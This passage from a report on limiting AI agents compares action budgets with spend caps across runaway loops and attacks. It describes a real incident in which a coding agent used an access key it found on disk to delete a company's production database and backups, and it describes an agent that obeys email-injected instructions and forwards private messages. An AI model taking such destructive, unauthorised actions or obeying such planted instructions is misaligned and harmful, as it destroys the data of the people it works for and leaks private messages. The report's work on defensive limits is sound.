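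The counts by cause are also uncertain. A second rater sorted all 110 entries and agreed only moderately with the first, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed well on poor cost visibility and on images, but many other entries fit more than one cause. For example, a request to turn off retries after a timeout could count as a retry loop or as a dropped setting. The raters agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.837, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. Another passage in the paper still describes a single rater assigning the causes, probably left over from an earlier draft.

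The catalog covers only spending, so it can't show how often agents do harm with cheap actions.

### Fast loops

Suppose a faulty agent makes one change every five seconds, and each change takes a 2-cent model call.

With only the action budget, the agent makes 20 changes in under two minutes and the program blocks the rest. If the model keeps retrying, its calls still cost about $346 a day. The agent makes 250 changes in 21 minutes before reaching the $5 cap if that is the only limit.

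With both limits, the agent makes 20 changes and then spends the rest of the $5 on refused attempts. The money runs out before any of the 20 changes stop counting toward the hourly limit, so the agent makes no more changes until the cap resets. Neither limit alone could hold this loop to 20 changes and $5 a day.

### Slow, costly loops

OpenClaw's "heartbeat" regularly checks for pending tasks. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, one user's agent ran this check every 30 minutes and sent about 120,000 tokens of context each time. Each check cost about $0.75, so about 25 checks overnight cost $18.75. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, another OpenClaw user mentions people who lost $20 overnight to a badly configured heartbeat.

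A budget of 20 actions an hour would never have stopped this agent. Two checks an hour are far below the limit, and a check that only calls the model doesn't count as an action. A $5 cap would have stopped it after six checks if the program reserved money before each call, or after seven if it added the cost after each call. If the cap reset at midnight, the agent could have spent another $5 before morning.

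A spend cap of $5 a day can allow hundreds of cheap model calls or a few expensive ones. If an operator limited the number of calls instead, staying under $5 at $0.75 a call would mean allowing one call every 3.6 hours. That limit would also apply to calls that cost a cent, which would make the agent useless for most work.

### Loops of reads

The spend cap also limits a loop of reads, but an action budget does so only if reads count toward it. Such loops can be hard to tell from ordinary work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 500 programming problems, four times per problem with each of eight models. Among the same model's runs on the same problem, the expensive ones contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. For the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats.

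Many of these runs still ended with a correct answer, so a rule that stopped an agent whenever it opened a file twice would interrupt a lot of useful work. A spend cap stops the agent only once the repetition has become expensive.

### The $1.6 million weekend

A story about an AI service for reviewing contracts has become a popular argument against relying on rate limits. In the original article, on the software news site SD Times, the service costs $1.58 per document. On Friday evening an agent gets a timeout and starts retrying. By Monday morning it has processed each of a thousand contracts a thousand times, at a total cost of about $1.6 million. Every request passes the gateway's checks, and the article concludes that "a slow retry loop passes every rate limit while burning money for hours".

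The article doesn't name the company, give a date or cite a source. *API Cost Protection*, a page by nate for the gateway vendor Zuplo, retells the story as an incident from early 2026 but cites only the SD Times article. The page opens with an agent that retries a call over a thousand times and runs up $1.6 million, but a thousand calls at $1.58 each would cost $1,580. The newsletter Apidays calls the story an example shared by Derric Gilling, whom nate credits with the analysis. Without a confirmed company, the story is best treated as an illustration.

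Its numbers also fit the argument poorly. Over the 63-hour weekend in the earlier example, each document gets about 16 attempts an hour, so a limit of 20 an hour per document would allow every attempt. But the thousand documents together produce almost 16,000 calls an hour. A limit of 20 an hour on the whole agent would allow about 1,260 calls over the weekend, which would cost roughly $2,000.

Any rate limit below a loop's speed slows the loop down, so the argument is wrong about rate limits in general. It holds for limits set to protect a server's capacity, which are usually far above the speed of a slow loop. If a call costs at most *p* dollars, a limit of 20 calls an hour caps spending at 20*p* dollars an hour. The heartbeat's calls cost $0.75 each, so its cap is $15 an hour, which is much too loose to protect a $5 budget.

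A $5 cap on the agent's own model calls might not have helped either. In the story, the review service makes the expensive model calls, and only the tool call is visible to the agent's program. The company would need a spend cap on the service's provider key. A $5 daily cap there would cover three documents.

SD Times proposes that gateways track each session's total cost and rate of spending and look for repeated requests. Its example is an agent that has sent 127 identical requests and spent $200 at $3.21 a minute. Detecting repetition could stop such an agent much sooner than a large monthly cap would. But an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished also sends identical requests, and a faulty agent may vary the wording each time. Repetition is therefore a good reason to alert someone, with a hard cap as the fallback.

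### Many small harmful actions

An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email might forward private messages one at a time. A spend cap allows many of these forwards because each forward uses the model very little. If each forward costs 2 cents, a $5 cap allows 250.

The action budget limits the agent to 20 actions an hour, so the total damage depends on how long the agent runs before somebody notices. It could send 240 messages in a 12-hour night and 1,260 over the 63-hour weekend.

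A low spend cap can be the tighter limit over a whole day. At 2 cents an action, the agent in this example runs out of money after 250 actions, well before the daily maximum of 480. An operator can't rely on this, because the model can request several actions in one call. With five actions per call, the same money would pay for 1,250 actions, so the agent would reach the action limit first.

Neither limit responds to the content of an action, so both treat a harmful message like a useful one.

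### One destructive action

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

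According to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, the agent deleted the data by calling Railway's API directly with a long-lived access key it had found on disk. Deletions through the API took effect immediately and couldn't be undone, while deletions in Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay. Railway later recovered the data.

No action budget above zero would have prevented the database deletion, and the model calls involved probably cost very little. Weighted points help only if deleting a database uses more points than the whole budget, in which case the rule works as a permission setting that blocks the deletion outright.

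Narrower permissions would have been more useful. According to Railway (2026), the key gave access to the whole account, so a key limited to the test environment would have made the call fail. A program could also require a person to approve any deletion, but only if the call passes through the program's checks.

Railway chose to make deletions reversible, so those made through the API now also take effect only after 48 hours. This protects customers even when the agent has too much access and nobody approves the call, but only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes an archive on Friday at 18:00, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work. People are much more likely to notice a missing production database over a weekend than a missing archive.

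### Tasks stopped halfway

A limit can cause damage by stopping an agent partway through changes that only work together. Suppose an agent is renaming a function in 30 files and runs out of actions after 20. The program that uses those files is now broken, and the agent can't repair it until earlier actions stop counting toward the limit.

One remedy is to check the remaining allowance before each task. If 95% of similar tasks cost 60 cents or less, the program can refuse new ones once spending passes $4.40 of a $5 cap. This leaves at most 12% of the budget unused. The same rule works for actions, so an agent with five actions left should wait before starting a task that usually needs 12.

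The program should base this check on past tasks, because the agent's own forecast is unreliable. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their token use before starting, the correlation with real use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated. Human estimates of difficulty were not much better. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

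The agent can also make interruptions harmless by editing copies of the 30 files and replacing the originals in one step at the end. Or the program could reserve two or three actions from the hourly budget for undoing or finishing a task.

Separate limits for each task keep one bad task from stopping all the others. With a $1 limit per task, a runaway task can spend only $1 of a $5 daily cap, leaving $4 for other tasks. AWS recommends limits per cycle of the agent loop, per task and per day, and reserves outright cutoffs for single runaway sessions.

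Stopping a task early wastes the money already spent on it, but some of those tasks would have failed anyway. Bai and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The agents seem to have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless problem, so they keep searching, and a task limit ends that search.

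### Outsiders who use up the allowance

A spending cap also makes it easier for an attacker to stop an agent. Without a cap, an attacker who floods the agent with requests runs up the owner's bill, which security researchers call "denial of wallet". A $5 daily cap limits the bill, but the attacker then only has to use up that $5 to stop the agent for the rest of the day.

Suppose anyone in a public chat channel can write to the agent, and each message can trigger ten turns. If every turn takes one action and costs 2 cents, two messages use up the hourly action budget, and 25 messages spread over the day use up the $5 daily limit. Someone who repeats this every day can keep the agent from doing anything for its owner, who still pays up to $150 a month.

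Khan doesn't regard spend caps as a defence against such attacks. Caps limit the loss whatever the cause, but the operator needs other measures to keep the agent working. The simplest is to let only known people write to the agent. If the agent has to serve the public, the operator can divide the allowance, for instance by giving all outsiders together $2 a day and 8 actions an hour and keeping the rest for the owner. A separate limit for each outsider makes sharing fairer, but an attacker can get around it by opening new accounts, so the group limit has to stay.

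This division doesn't protect against an attacker who works through the owner's tasks, for example by sending long documents, so those tasks still need their own limits.

### How much the same task varies

To choose a cap, an operator needs to know how much normal work costs, but that cost varies even between runs of the same task. Three studies from 2026 measured this for coding agents.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran five programming tasks a total of 2,700 times on the model Kimi K3, varying the task descriptions and the level of reasoning effort. Each combination ran 15 times. Costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so roughly two thirds of runs cost between the median divided by 1.34 and the median times 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of runs cost less than 1.6 times the median and 99% cost less than twice the median.

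The other two studies fit Smékal's spread fairly well. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents repeated each task ten times, and the largest run typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the smallest, which is the ratio Smékal's spread implies for ten runs. For four runs it implies a ratio of 1.8, and Bai and colleagues measured about 2.

Bai and colleagues also found runs of the same task that differed by a factor of 30, a gap that would almost never occur with the spread Smékal found. Smékal's tasks were probably easier, since agents solved four of the five at least 98% of the time. An agent that rarely gets stuck has few very expensive runs. A cap of twice the usual cost therefore seems about right for an agent's routine tasks, but it would stop more of the hard ones.

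Any change to the setup calls for new cost measurements. In Smékal's tests, the average cost rose from 12 cents a run at the lowest reasoning effort to 56 cents at the highest. A cap based on low-effort runs would stop most high-effort runs. Reducing a full task description to a short user story raised the cost by 30% on average and by 115% on one task.

For a new kind of task, one trial run makes costs much easier to predict. Smékal used one low-effort run costing 11 cents, together with the pattern from the other four tasks, to predict the cost of every other combination. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the real cost in 90% of cases. If high effort costs about 4.8 times as much as low effort, an 11-cent trial predicts 53 cents, and the cap would be about $1. These figures are for averages over 15 runs, so a cap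 on single runs needs to be a little higher.

### Choosing the numbers

An operator can start by recording the cost and number of actions for each task, hour and day over a few weeks of normal use, with a generous hard cap in place. A cap at the 95th percentile of normal tasks would stop one normal task in 20, and a cap at the 99th would stop one in 100. Estimating the 99th percentile takes at least a hundred tasks. A month of daily totals isn't enough, because the highest of 30 days is only about the 97th percentile.

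An agent that takes 24 actions between 12:45 and 13:15 may show only 12 in each clock hour, but a sliding hourly limit of 20 would have stopped it. The operator should therefore measure past use with the same kind of window as the limit.

The percentile shows how often a cap would stop normal work. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what each stop costs and how much money a runaway agent could lose. Suppose an operator expects one runaway in 100 days, the runaway spends the whole daily cap, and each false stop costs $20 of somebody's time.

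| Daily cap | Normal days stopped | Cost of false stops | Loss from the runaway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 10 | $200 | $3 | $203 |
| $5 | 4 | $80 | $5 | $85 |
| $10 | 1 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| $20 | 0 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $50 | 0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |

In this example, a $20 cap has the lowest total cost, and the $5 default costs about four times as much. If a false stop costs only $2, because the owner can continue the next morning, the totals for $5 and $10 are almost the same, at $13 and $12. A low cap therefore suits a hobby project better than a business. The cap also has to suit the workload. The OpenClaw user who wrote the Hugging Face post spent over $400 on Claude in a week, about $57 a day, so a $5 cap would have stopped that agent every day.

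The same comparison usually supports a tighter limit for actions, because a wrong action can cost much more than a model call. Suppose each wrong action takes $3 of someone's time to undo and nobody checks the agent for 12 hours overnight. A faulty agent could cause $720 of repairs at 20 actions an hour, or $2,160 at 60. Checking every six hours would halve the loss without causing false stops, so an operator whose agent keeps reaching its limit might do better to check more often and raise the limit.

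A limit that is far too low may protect nothing, because people raise it so high that the agent never reaches it, as the team with the limit of 10,000 did. A limit slightly above that team's normal use would have kept most of the protection.

### Fixed, sliding and cost-based budgets compared

The table assumes that reads are free and that the program reserves enough money to cover each model call before making it. The figure for small harmful actions in the last column assumes one action per 2-cent call.

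| | Fixed window, 20 actions an hour | Exact sliding window, 20 actions an hour | Cost budget, $5 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most in any hour | 40 actions | 20 actions | $10 around a midnight reset, $5 if rolling |
| Most in any 24 hours | 500 actions | 480 actions | $10 with a midnight reset, $5 if rolling |
| Fast loop | limits changes but not cost | limits changes but not cost | limits cost, and changes only indirectly |
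| Slow, costly loop | misses it | misses it | stops it |
| Loop of reads | misses it | misses it | stops it |
| Many small harmful actions | up to 40 in a burst, then 20 an hour | 20 in any hour | about 250 for each $5 |
| One destructive action | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Longest wait once the limit is reached | just under an hour | an hour | a day |
| What an outsider must use up to block the agent | 20 actions | 20 actions | $5 of model use |
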